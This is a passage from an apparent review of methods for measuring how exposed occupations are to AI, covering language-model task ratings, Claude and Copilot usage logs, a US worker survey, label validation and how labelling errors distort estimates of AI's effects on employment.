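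- They compared the scores with records of conversations with Claude, which do not rely on workers' reports. An activity one interquartile range higher in exposure ranked about half an interquartile range higher in its share of conversations.

Each result makes it less likely that the index only reflects public talk about AI, but none rules out a shared bias. The human raters may have held beliefs that the models' ratings also reflect. Newer models may also have learned from their training texts what people already use AI for. In one of six comparisons between older and newer models, the newer model's ratings had shifted towards activities common in Claude conversations. Henseke and colleagues could not tell whether this shift came from information about AI use or from a better understanding of the work.

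### Tasks missing from the list

Even perfect ratings would give a wrong score for an occupation if its task list were incomplete. The effect of a missing task depends on how exposed it is to AI and how much time it takes.

The invented paralegal in the first section had five tasks and a score of 0.45. Suppose she also spends 20% of her time on a task missing from that list, checking drafts written by AI. The five listed tasks then fill 80% of her time and contribute 0.36 to her score. If AI cannot speed up the checking, her true score is 0.36. If it can do so directly, her score is 0.56, and she moves into the "highly exposed" group.

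The British survey's 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours, so the index in effect gives the rest of each job the same exposure as the part the survey covers. The AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.66 when Henseke and colleagues instead treated all the other work as unexposed, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when they treated it as fully exposed. The original assumption works better than either extreme, though it could still be wrong for particular jobs.

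Applying the same method to an OECD survey with different questions about tasks produced similar scores. The two sets had a correlation of 0.94 across 32 combinations of occupation and industry, so the ranking of broad groups evidently does not depend much on the choice of task list. This agreement is less reassuring for new tasks, because both surveys may omit them.

Even a complete list of tasks would leave out part of the job. Eloundou and colleagues point out that competent work can depend on skills that nobody writes down, and that some tasks must be finished before others can start. A paralegal who can draft a witness statement in half the time may still have to wait a week to interview the witness before starting.

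### Ratings based on evidence

Most exposure scores rely on a language model's existing associations between a task and AI. The model gives no evidence for its scores, and its associations may be out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a growing gap between what the 2023 scores can show and how policy research uses them. Mouchel and colleagues tried to improve on those scores by giving raters evidence and an updated rubric.

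Seven freely downloadable models rated all 18,796 pairs of task and occupation in O*NET. The rubric kept the four classes and the 50% time threshold, but described an AI system of 2026 that can browse the web, carry out several steps in a row and work in ordinary office software. For each pair, the models rated exposure once without extra context and once with it. The context had three parts:

- up to five passages from a collection of about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts, which a search program selected for their relevance to the task
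- six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face
- instructions to divide the task into two to five parts and base the label on the part that takes most of the time.

The last rule prevents a small amount of paperwork from making a mostly physical task count as exposed.

The researchers then combined the seven models' scores in two ways. One was a simple average. For the other, which they call calibration, they chose weights that brought the combined scores as close as possible to a measure of how much people used Claude for each task. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1.

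Calibration had the unintended effect of favoring the model with the lowest average score, Qwen3, which received 51% of the weight. Two of the other models received none. About 92% of tasks had no recorded Claude use, so the usage measure averaged only 0.067, while Qwen3's scores averaged 0.205. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component, so the best fit relied heavily on Qwen3.

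The table compares GPT-4's 2023 labels with the four new versions. The first three columns are AUCs, which measure how well the scores separate two groups of tasks. The first column covers tasks with and without Claude use, the second makes the same comparison only among tasks that GPT-4 labeled exposed, and the third covers physical tasks and all others. The last column is the correlation between occupations' scores and their Claude use.

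| Version | Claude use, all tasks | Claude use, exposed tasks only | Physical or not | Correlation for occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels, 2023 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.815 | 0.640 |
| No context, simple average | 0.813 | 0.653 | 0.915 | 0.602 |
| No context, calibrated | 0.821 | 0.670 | 0.914 | 0.635 |
| Context, simple average | 0.797 | 0.642 | 0.885 | 0.662 |
| Context, calibrated | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.866 | 0.686 |

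The new ratings separate tasks better than GPT-4's old labels, partly because their scale is finer. The old labels allow only three scores, so many tasks are tied. Rounding the new ratings to the same three values eliminated their advantage across the full set of tasks, but not among the tasks GPT-4 had labelled as exposed, where the old labels do little better than guessing.

This improvement must come from using several newer models with the new rubric rather than from context, because the versions without context separate tasks at least as well. Context did help for occupations, raising the correlation with Claude use from 0.602 to 0.662 for the simple average. It changed the distances between occupations' scores more than their order.

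The usage data are not fully independent of GPT-4's labels either. Anthropic's measure counts a task as used only if GPT-4's 2023 labels rated it as exposed, so it cannot reveal tasks that people use Claude for but GPT-4 rated as unexposed. It can still identify such tasks for the new versions. The calibrated index rated 304 of 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed, including some that involve writing, such as nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories. These ratings are not necessarily errors, since people may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes.

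### The integration weight

GPT-4 classified far more tasks as needing additional software or images than the newer models did, so any comparison between them depends on the integration weight. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Integration weight | GPT-4 labels, 2023 | Context, simple average | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
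| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated index gives about 6 million fewer exposed workers than GPT-4's labels at the usual weight of 0.5, but about 6 million more at 0.25. Changing only the weight, while keeping GPT-4's labels the same, can move the count based on those labels from 5.5 million to 74.1 million.

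Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle the right weight, because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. But data can show which weight best matches current use. Henseke and colleagues estimated this weight by comparing how strongly direct and software-dependent exposure predicted workers' reported AI use. Their estimate was about 0.34 for their main rater, between −0.08 and 0.73 for seven others, and 2.04 for the ninth. Replacing the weight of 0.5 with each rater's own estimate changed the AUC by less than 0.01. In the US data, the calibrated index's correlation with Claude use also varies little, from 0.65 at a weight of 1 to 0.70 at 0.25.

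How much weight an exposure index should give to software that does not yet exist depends on what the index is for. Evidence can show that a product now exists and that its tasks have become directly exposed, but even a precise measure of adoption would describe only the past. A job centre helping people who are out of work this year might reasonably give unbuilt software little weight, while a school system planning courses for the next decade might give it much more.

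### The shift towards better-paid jobs

The new ratings also change which workers appear exposed. Mouchel and colleagues divided US workers into five equal groups by the typical pay of their occupation. In the lowest-paid fifth, average exposure fell from 0.177 on GPT-4's labels to 0.127 with context and 0.086 with both context and calibration. In the highest-paid fifth, it fell from 0.498 to 0.493 and then to 0.418.

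The gap in exposure between the highest-paid and lowest-paid fifths of workers was almost the same on GPT-4's labels (0.32) and the calibrated index (0.33). But the highest-paid fifth's exposure was 2.8 times the lowest-paid fifth's on GPT-4's labels and 4.9 times on the calibrated index. Switching from the labels to the index also lowered the share of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 4.7% to 0.5% in the lowest-paid fifth, and raised it from 34.2% to 38.4% in the highest-paid. A retraining programme with this threshold would therefore direct more of its help to well-paid workers if it used the calibrated index.

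Some of this shift may be an artefact. Claude's users do mostly office and technical work, and calibration favours models that give low scores wherever Claude use is rare, even if AI could help there. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the uncalibrated version for measuring what AI can do. That version has a similar problem, because the news articles come mainly from English-language business and technology outlets, which report more on AI in offices than in physical work. Some low-paid jobs may score low only because these outlets haven't covered AI doing them.

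### What the evidence adds

The strongest argument for this approach is that people can check the ratings. A critic can see which passages a model read, how it divided the task and which part determined the label. GPT-4's 2023 labels give a critic no reasoning to examine. Researchers can also update the scores as the evidence changes and compare dated versions task by task.

It is much less clear whether the evidence makes the ratings more accurate. Company announcements may exaggerate what a product can do, and the articles are part of the same public discussion that may bias both models and workers. The experiment added the passages, job facts and instructions all at once, so it cannot show which lowered the scores. The models were fairly small and may have underestimated what larger systems can do.

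No outside group has checked the labels against human judgement. During development, people and other language models chose between the new labels and scores based on the old ones, but Mouchel and colleagues do not count the results as evidence because they had selected tasks on which their labels looked better. They propose a fairer test in which people with experience of each occupation label a random sample of the disputed tasks.

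Even experienced workers would only be estimating how much time AI could save. Researchers could test the rubric's claim directly by timing workers on the same task with and without AI and having others judge the quality of the results. Such trials would be too expensive for 18,796 tasks, but a random sample of a few hundred would provide reference labels that do not depend on anyone's opinion of what AI can do.

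## Indicators built from records of AI use

AI companies already have records of what people ask their systems to do, and these are cheaper to gather than evidence from timed trials. Counting real requests avoids having to guess what AI could do. But the conversations have no task or occupation codes, so a language model has to assign them, and its errors carry over into the indicator.

### How Anthropic labels a conversation

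Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), using a million Claude conversations from one week in December 2024. O*NET has too many tasks to fit into one prompt, so they had Claude arrange them in a tree with 12 broad groups, 474 middle groups and 19,530 individual tasks. The labelling has three steps:

1. Claude answers yes or no to whether the conversation might involve an occupational task.
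2. If so, Claude picks the closest broad group, then the closest middle group within it, and finally one O*NET task.
3. Claude judges how the person used it. Handing over a whole request counts as automation, and so does pasting in one error message after another. Refining a draft together, asking for an explanation or having one's own work checked counts as augmentation.

A program then assigns the conversation to the occupation that includes the task. If several occupations include it, the program divides the conversation equally among them, regardless of how many people work in each.

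The user's job is rarely clear from the conversation, so someone planning their own meals can add to the count for dietitians. Handa and colleagues estimated that 23% of the conversations that passed the first step were not for work, and most of these still matched an occupational task.

### From conversations to observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned such labels into a score that they call observed exposure. Their data come from August and November 2025. They cover work-related conversations and also requests that other companies' software sends to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. As Mouchel and colleagues write out the rule, the score of a task is

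U × F × A.

- U is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related observations, about 0.0025% of the traffic, and 0 if it has fewer.
- F, the feasibility filter, is 1 if GPT-4's 2023 labels put the task in any of the exposed classes (E1, E2 or E3), and 0 if they put it in E0.
- A runs from 0.5, if all the use is augmentation, to 1, if all of it is automation.

The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. Claude estimated those times too.

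The invented paralegal from the first section shows how the parts combine. The observations and automation shares are also invented.

| Task | Share of time | GPT-4 class | Observations | Automated | Task score | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standard letters and clauses | 0.25 | E1 | 5,000 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Search the firm's old cases | 0.30 | E2 | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Interview witnesses in person | 0.20 | E0 | 400 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
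| Sort scanned photographs and exhibits | 0.10 | E3 | 150 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Carry papers to the courthouse | 0.15 | E0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation score | 1.00 | | | | | 0.225 |

Her observed exposure is half her exposure score of 0.45. In the real data, the gap is wider for computer and mathematical occupations, where observed exposure is 33% and the score based on GPT-4's labels is 94%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%.

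Once a task passes the minimum, its volume of use no longer affects its score. A task with 100 observations scores the same as one with a million if the automated share is equal. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the minimum, the extra weight for automation and the use of the 2023 labels are judgement calls, but report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternatives.

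### Why the filter prevents an independent test

In the table, 400 conversations concern interviewing witnesses. Paralegals might be asking Claude to prepare questions or summarise the answers. That is some evidence that AI helps with the task and that GPT-4's label of E0 may be wrong. But the filter uses that same label to set the task's score to zero, however many conversations there are. A researcher who checks the label against observed exposure will find no exposure in either and count this as agreement. Without the filter, the task would score 0.60 and the paralegal's total would rise from 0.225 to 0.345.

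The filter does suit Anthropic's own question, which is how much of the work that AI could speed up is already seeing automated use.

The unfiltered data are a better test. Tasks that GPT-4 put in E0 make up more than 40% of all tasks but only 3% of Claude use. This broadly supports the 2023 labels and means the filter removes little of total use. The evidence is still not fully independent, because conversations with Claude consist of text. A model that has to match each conversation to the closest task will tend to pick one that involves writing or information, and GPT-4 usually rated such tasks as exposed.

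### Microsoft's measure

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) matches about 100,000 randomly chosen US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024, to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and occur in many occupations. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted and what the AI did. A program ranks the activities by their similarity to each summary, and GPT-4o then labels every activity as a match or not. On average, a conversation matches about three activities for the user's goal and six for the AI's actions.

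An activity counts towards an occupation's score if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. It then adds

completion rate × scope share × weight of the activity in the occupation.

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which, according to a language model, the AI finished what the user asked for. The scope share is the share in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity with a completion rate of 0.8, a scope share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then average the two.

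The Copilot scores have no feasibility filter, so comparing them with the 2023 ratings is more informative. The two correlate at 0.73 across occupations, weighted by employment. The level of the scores is less meaningful because it depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold. Tomlinson and colleagues chose that threshold to spread occupations out, and they recommend using the scores to compare occupations.

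### Checks of the labels against people

Several teams have compared such labels with human judgement. Handa and colleagues checked their own labels by hand, and Tomlinson and colleagues used annotators. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tested Microsoft's completion classifier on a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), machine learning graduates checked the O*NET labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given to software tools for AI agents. These tools are a different kind of record, but they raise the same labelling problem.

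| Label | Items checked | People and model | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET task (Handa and colleagues) | 150 conversations | 86% judged acceptable | – |
| Type of automation or augmentation (Handa and colleagues) | 150 conversations | 90.7% judged the best label | – |
| Work activities (Tomlinson and colleagues) | 195 conversations | kappa about 0.40 | kappa about 0.51 |
| Task completed or not (Hicke and Tomlinson) | 300 conversations | kappa 0.29 and 0.12 | kappa 0.25 |
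| O*NET group (*How are AI agents used?*) | 100 tool servers | 78% agreement, kappa 0.32 | – |

The 86% comes from the easiest kind of check, in which the checkers saw Claude's label and decided whether it was acceptable. Several O*NET tasks may be acceptable for one conversation. The conversations also came from users who chose to send feedback, so they may not be typical. *How are AI agents used?* criticises this design and hid the model's label from its own checkers. It still relied on broad groups of tasks, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed less than 70% of the time at finer levels.

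In the Copilot check, people and the model agreed on well over 90% of individual decisions, but only because most of the 332 activities obviously do not fit a given conversation. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was moderate, which Tomlinson and colleagues attribute to unclear boundaries between activities.

The completion labels are the least reliable. Hicke and Tomlinson, who did the labelling themselves, often disagreed about conversations without a concrete task, such as one where the user only says "Hi". Their sample contained equal numbers of completed, partly completed and uncompleted conversations, which made it harder to label than everyday use. They estimate that on the full collection, one of them would agree with the model 72% of the time and the other 81%. Some errors average out when conversations are grouped by activity, since activities with higher completion rates tend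 to get more thumbs-up ratings from users (a correlation above 0.75).

Microsoft's later study of workplace conversations, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), reuses the labelling procedure and refers readers to the original validation. That validation used consumer conversations, and office documents and internal messages may be easier or harder to label.

Validating an occupational indicator requires comparing labels with users' jobs, but all these checks compare labels only with the text the checker reads.

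### A survey that starts with the job

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, from the worker's occupation to the use of AI. They added questions to a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 and pooled four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, which included nearly 14,000 workers.

Respondents type in their job title, and about 40% pick one of the suggestions shown as they type. An autocoder shows the others the five most likely occupations, and the survey drops the 4% of workers who reject all five. The worker therefore makes the final coding decision. The survey then lists the ten most important O*NET activities for that occupation, and the respondent ticks those that are part of the job (4.7 on average). Those who use generative AI at work also tick the activities it regularly helps with.

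An activity's adoption rate is the number of users divided by the number of workers who do the activity. The highest rate is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Rates for occupations range from 5.3% for animal caretakers to 87.3% for computer and information research scientists. The rankings are fairly stable between waves, with correlations of about 0.8 for occupations and 0.75 for activities.

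Researchers can use these rates to test exposure scores without relying on a model to label conversations. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score explains.

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across work activities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels, integration weight 0 | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4 labels, integration weight 0.5 | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4 labels, integration weight 1 | 50% | 44% |
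| Webb's patent-based score | 23% | – |
| Felten and colleagues' ability-based score | 53% | – |

GPT-4's labels fit the survey best when tasks that need further software get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues found that the same labels fit Claude use best when those tasks get a weight of 0.5. The best weight therefore depends on whose use is measured, possibly because workers in the survey may use any AI product, including ones built for their trade, whereas Claude's records cover only one company's systems.

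The scores are much worse at predicting an individual's use of AI. Detailed occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether workers use AI, and GPT-4's labels explain 8%. For the use of AI in a particular activity, the activity itself explains 11% of the variation, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Some people use AI throughout their job, while colleagues with the same duties do not use it at all.

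Clerical jobs show some of the largest gaps. Exposure predicts that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but 16.8% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, compliance rules and limited technical skills hold adoption back. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers show the opposite gap, with 49% reporting that they use AI against a prediction of 21%. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes such cases to the planning and communication in manual jobs. Chance is another possible explanation. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that sample size a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The largest gaps will therefore tend to come from samples with large chance errors.

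### How one letter reaches the wrong occupation

Bick and colleagues also compared the survey with conversation data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The table shows the most common activity in each source and its percentage of all AI use in that source.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
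| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Collect information from paper or digital sources | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 | 6.6 |
| Direct an organisation's operations or procedures | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 43.0 |

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit documents. But O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract, and lists it separately for only a few occupations. A model that reads a conversation without knowing the user's job tends to classify it as editing rather than as the larger task.

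Suppose 100 people paste in a letter and ask Claude to make it shorter and more polite: 45 paralegals, 30 teachers, 20 sales managers and 5 editors. The model reasonably labels all 100 requests as editing. If the task list has editing only under editors, all 100 count as use by editors, 20 times the true number, and none is counted for the other three occupations. A minimum count can make this worse. If paralegals make 150 such requests and the model assigns 100 to editing and 50 to drafting legal documents, the drafting task falls below Anthropic's minimum of 100 and scores zero.

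More conversations would not fix this error, because they would be misclassified in the same way. The error makes use look concentrated in a few categories. The ten most common activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the three sets of conversations, compared with 22% in the survey.

The sources agree more on how activities rank than on their shares. The survey's shares correlate at only 0.10 to 0.34 with those from the conversations, but the rank correlations are 0.35 to 0.57. A single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each set of conversations. Grouping the 332 activities into 37 raises the correlation to 0.54 with both ChatGPT and Claude, but only to 0.21 with Copilot. Confusion between similar activities therefore explains part of the disagreement. Differences in users, products and dates probably explain some of the rest. For example,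 the Copilot conversations are from 2024, while the survey began asking about tasks in August 2025.

The survey's figure of 0.1% for editing also does not measure how much editing people do with AI, because respondents could tick editing only if it was among the ten activities listed for their occupation. Earlier waves asked about basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, as it does in OpenAI's data. "Editing" is thus a reasonable label for what the AI did, but it is a mistake to infer from it who made the request.

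Knowing the user's job would help interpret these records. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026) labels work messages from users whose occupation group is known, covering eight groups such as legal and sales, and examines whether they use AI for activities outside their usual role. Generic activities can also distort this measure, because a lawyer who edits a contract could appear to be doing an editor's job. According to Bick and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers therefore label widely shared activities as generic instead of assigning them to an occupation.

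### What logs and surveys leave out

A company's logs record what its users typed, at a scale no survey can match and without relying on memory. They contain nothing about people who do not use the product. The number of conversations about a task equals the number of people who do the task, times the share of them who use AI for it, times the average number of conversations per user. Suppose 1,000 people write reports and 200 write code, and half of each group use AI. If each user needs one conversation for a report or ten for a program, the logs will contain 500 conversations about reports and 1,000 about code. Coding makes up two-thirds of the total, although fewer people write code and the same share of each group uses AI.

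The users of one product may also differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use, but only 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations. These occupations are inferred from the tasks, so a biologist who asks for help with code may count as a programmer. The figures therefore reflect both an unusual set of users and the labelling error described above, and the two cannot be separated using the logs alone.

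Surveys cover people who do not use AI and products that no single company can track. But respondents have to remember their use and recognise it as AI. Someone who accepts a sentence suggested by an email program may not think of it as generative AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound. Their respondents are paid members of an online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than other workers, although a survey that recruited people from randomly selected addresses found similar ChatGPT use. Their survey also covers only ten activities per occupation, which leaves out part of each job.

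Exposure ratings cover every task in O*NET, including tasks nobody yet uses AI for, but they do not measure actual use. All three kinds of evidence put computing and information work near the top and most manual work near the bottom. They differ most on clerical jobs, which the ratings place much higher than the survey does.

### What a zero means

Most O*NET tasks have an observed exposure of zero. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. AI may not help with many of their tasks, but a zero can also have other causes.

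Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. GPT-4 rated this task as directly exposed, yet Anthropic has not observed anyone using Claude for it. The law or the need for human checks may prevent such use, or pharmacies may use a specialised product that Anthropic's data doesn't cover. Recorded use can also be zero because of the feasibility filter, as with the witness interviews, or because a conversation was assigned to another task.

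Small occupations are more likely to score zero because Anthropic's minimum is a number of observations, not a rate. If one worker in 100 has a recorded conversation about a task, an occupation with a million workers produces 10,000 observations and meets the minimum. An occupation with 5,000 workers produces 50 and scores zero, even though its adoption rate is the same.

No survey respondent reported using AI to record service or repair activities. Zeros like this are uncertain because the published rates include activities with as few as 20 responses. Even if 14% of workers used AI for an activity, a random sample of 20 would contain no users about one time in 20.

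Massenkoff and McCrory use workers with zero observed exposure as a comparison group when they look for effects of AI on unemployment. Some of those workers may be using AI in ways that Anthropic's data do not show.

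## How labelling errors change estimated effects on jobs

Studies of AI's effect on jobs compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, and wrong labels mix the two groups. For example, if some workers with zero observed exposure do use AI, a comparison group of such workers may already include some of AI's effects. The size and direction of the resulting error depend on which jobs are mislabelled.

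### The before-and-after comparison

The usual method, called difference-in-differences, is to divide occupations into a more exposed and a less exposed group, then compare how employment changed in each after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If employment fell by 2% in the more exposed group and grew by 2% in the less exposed group, the estimated effect is the difference, −4 percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed employment equally in both groups, such as a recession that cut employment everywhere by 3%.

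A difference-in-differences estimate assumes that more and less exposed occupations would have changed by the same amount without AI. Economists can't observe this, so they check whether the two groups moved in parallel before AI tools were released. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) compared US occupations above and below the median exposure score. After ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings in the more exposed half rose by about $95 relative to the other half, and unemployment rose by 1.2 percentage points. But the groups were already diverging before the release, so the paper concludes that AI is unlikely to have caused these changes.

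### Random errors shrink the effect

In the simplest case, each occupation has a yes/no label and the errors are unrelated to the outcome. This means that truly exposed occupations change by the same amount on average whether their label is right or wrong, and so do unexposed ones. Let c be the change in truly unexposed occupations and D the true effect of exposure. If a share p₁ of the occupations labelled exposed are truly exposed, and a share p₀ of the rest are, the average changes are

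labelled exposed: c + p₁ × D

the rest: c + p₀ × D.

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (p₁ − p₀) × D.

In the example, c is 2 and D is −4. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.1, employment falls by 1.2% in the labelled group (2 − 0.8 × 4) and grows by 1.6% in the rest (2 − 0.1 × 4). The measured gap is −2.8 percentage points instead of −4.

More data would make the estimate of −2.8 more precise but would not bring it closer to the true effect. With a less accurate rater, truly exposed occupations might make up 0.6 of the group labelled exposed and 0.2 of the other group, and the same employment records would then give a gap of −1.6. Random errors also make a real effect easier to miss, because detecting an effect 0.7 times as large takes about twice as much data. These errors cannot reverse the effect's direction as long as the group labelled exposed has the larger share of truly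 exposed occupations. Errors in occupation coding have the same effects, because they can put workers in the wrong group.

Numerical scores can also distort the estimated effect if their scale is wrong, even when they rank occupations correctly. Suppose three occupations have true exposures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their employment falls by 1, 2.5 and 4 points. That is a fall of 5 points for each one-unit increase in exposure. If a cautious rater scores the occupations 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, an economist using these scores would estimate a fall of 15 points per unit.

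Dividing each score by its spread helps put scores on a common scale. However, Ogut and Yin (2026) point out in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* that this does not generally make scores comparable, because the spread includes noise as well as real differences in exposure. A rater may also stretch one part of the scale and compress another. A study that uses only one score therefore estimates an effect specific to that score.

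### Errors that follow another cause

Labelling errors distort estimates more when they are related to something else that affects jobs. Suppose AI has no effect on employment, but employment in remote-friendly jobs fell by 5% for other reasons and didn't change in other jobs. A rater who treats computer work as a sign of exposure will label many remote-friendly jobs as exposed. If remote-friendly jobs make up 70% of the labelled group and 30% of the rest, employment falls by 3.5% in the labelled group and 1.5% in the rest. An economist comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute the 2-point difference to AI.

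If AI also has an effect, the two parts add up:

measured gap = (p₁ − p₀) × D + (r₁ − r₀) × R,

where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of remote-friendly jobs in the two groups and R is the change in those jobs that AI did not cause. The table uses the same shares as before.

| True effect of AI (D) | Other change in remote-friendly jobs (R) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 0 | −5 | −2.0 |
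| −4 | −5 | −4.8 |
| −4 | +5 | −0.8 |
| −4 | +10 | +1.2 |

Labelling errors can make the estimated effect on jobs smaller or larger than the true effect, or reverse its direction. An economist who assumes that they always lead to an underestimate could therefore be badly wrong.

Some of this problem would remain even with perfect labels, because exposed jobs really are more likely to allow remote work. In the example where AI has no effect, comparing jobs with the same scope for remote work would remove the false gap. But this method works only for causes the economist has thought of and can measure.

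### When the outcome influences the label

When a newer language model rates a job's exposure, its training data may already include information about what happened to that job. GPT-4 produced its widely used labels in 2023, before most of the employment changes that researchers now study. More recent training data probably includes many reports of junior programmers struggling to find work and articles blaming AI for it.

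Suppose half of all office occupations lost 6% of their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, while the other half did not change. If newspapers blamed AI for the losses, a model later trained on those articles might label 80% of the shrinking occupations as exposed to AI but only 20% of the stable ones. Employment would then fall by 4.8% in the labelled group and 1.2% in the rest. The apparent effect of −3.6 percentage points would come entirely from the influence of the news coverage on the labels.

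Information about how people use AI could make a rating more accurate, since widespread use is evidence that AI can help with a task. But it also makes the score depend more on what firms have adopted and less on what AI could do. If firms turn to AI when they cannot afford new staff, occupations with weak hiring will get higher scores, even though the weak hiring came first.

Henseke and colleagues looked for signs that newer models had learned from AI's spread. Average ratings did not rise steadily across model generations. They fell from 0.40 to 0.29 for Google's models, and rose from 0.35 to 0.46 before returning to 0.35 for OpenAI's. Newer models' ratings had not clearly shifted towards jobs whose workers reported using AI, although one model's had shifted towards tasks common in Claude conversations. These tests covered AI use, not job losses, so newer models may still rate some occupations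 higher because those occupations have been shrinking.

Replacing an old score with a new one midway through a study is risky. Yin and her co-authors, quoted by Northwestern University, warn that rerunning an old rubric with a new model introduces systematic bias relative to the original scores. An apparent rise in exposure could then come from the change of model.

### One dataset, several answers

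Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of exposure score matters by keeping the employment data and method the same and changing only which language model produced the ratings. In data on individual workers, the largest estimated effect was 2.4 times the smallest. In data on US counties, the estimate ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and statistically insignificant, depending on the model.

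Random errors or differences in scale could explain the 2.4-fold range, which would arise, for example, if p₁ − p₀ were 0.72 for one rater and 0.30 for another. The change of direction between counties is harder to explain this way. Researchers usually calculate a county's exposure by averaging the scores of its occupations, so a disagreement about a few common jobs can change which counties appear most exposed. If one county has many managers and another has many accountants, a model that gives managers high scores may rank the two counties in the opposite order from a model that does not.

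In an article for IZA World of Labor, Yin describes the county results more strongly, saying that exposure predicted employment losses under one model and gains under another. The positive estimate was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of gains. Still, a researcher using only the first model could have reported a clear loss that the second model's ratings would not support.

The range is wider when the scores come from different methods. Ogut and Yin matched six exposure measures to about 8.9 million records from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, for 2015 to 2024. The estimated change in employment after 2022 differed elevenfold between measures. Webb's patent-based score also gave an estimate with the opposite sign to those from the scores based on language models. Webb's score may measure a different kind of AI, so part of this range may reflect different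 definitions of exposure rather than errors. More and less exposed occupations were also following different trends before 2022, so none of the six estimates isolates the effect of AI.

Scores built from records of AI use have the same problem. In Yin and Ogut's analysis, switching only the AI platform that supplied the records changed the employment estimate by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and enterprise records from the same company gave estimates with opposite signs. If programmers are heavily overrepresented among a platform's users, a slump in technology hiring can look like an effect of AI.

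In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that estimates for unemployment differed less between scores. They compared the most exposed US workers with everyone else, before and after the start of 2024, using five measures of exposure. Only the two measures produced by language models showed a detectable relative rise in unemployment, of about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. One of these was GPT-4's set of scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The human raters' scores from that paper, made with nearly the same rubric, showed no detectable rise.

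The language models may have identified exposed jobs more accurately, in which case the other scores hid a small real effect. Or the models' errors may have been correlated with something else that raised unemployment. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the differences are small enough that they could also be partly due to chance.

### Pooling nine estimates

Henseke and colleagues included the disagreement between raters in their estimates. They repeated each analysis nine times, once with each language model's scores, and reported all nine results. They also averaged the nine estimates and calculated a combined uncertainty with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

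total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/9) × variance between the nine estimates.

Sampling variance measures how much an estimate would change with a different sample of workers or vacancies, and rater variance measures how much it would change with a different rater. The pooled standard error is the square root of their sum, and the raters' share is rater variance divided by that sum.

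The first analysis covered the pay of 279,709 British employees between 2017 and early 2026. More exposed jobs tend to pay more, and the analysis tested whether that advantage had changed. It compared occupations one interquartile range apart in exposure, roughly the distance from the 29th to the 81st percentile. The pay advantage was about 2% smaller in 2023 to 2026 than in 2022, with estimates from the nine raters between 1.8% and 2.2%.

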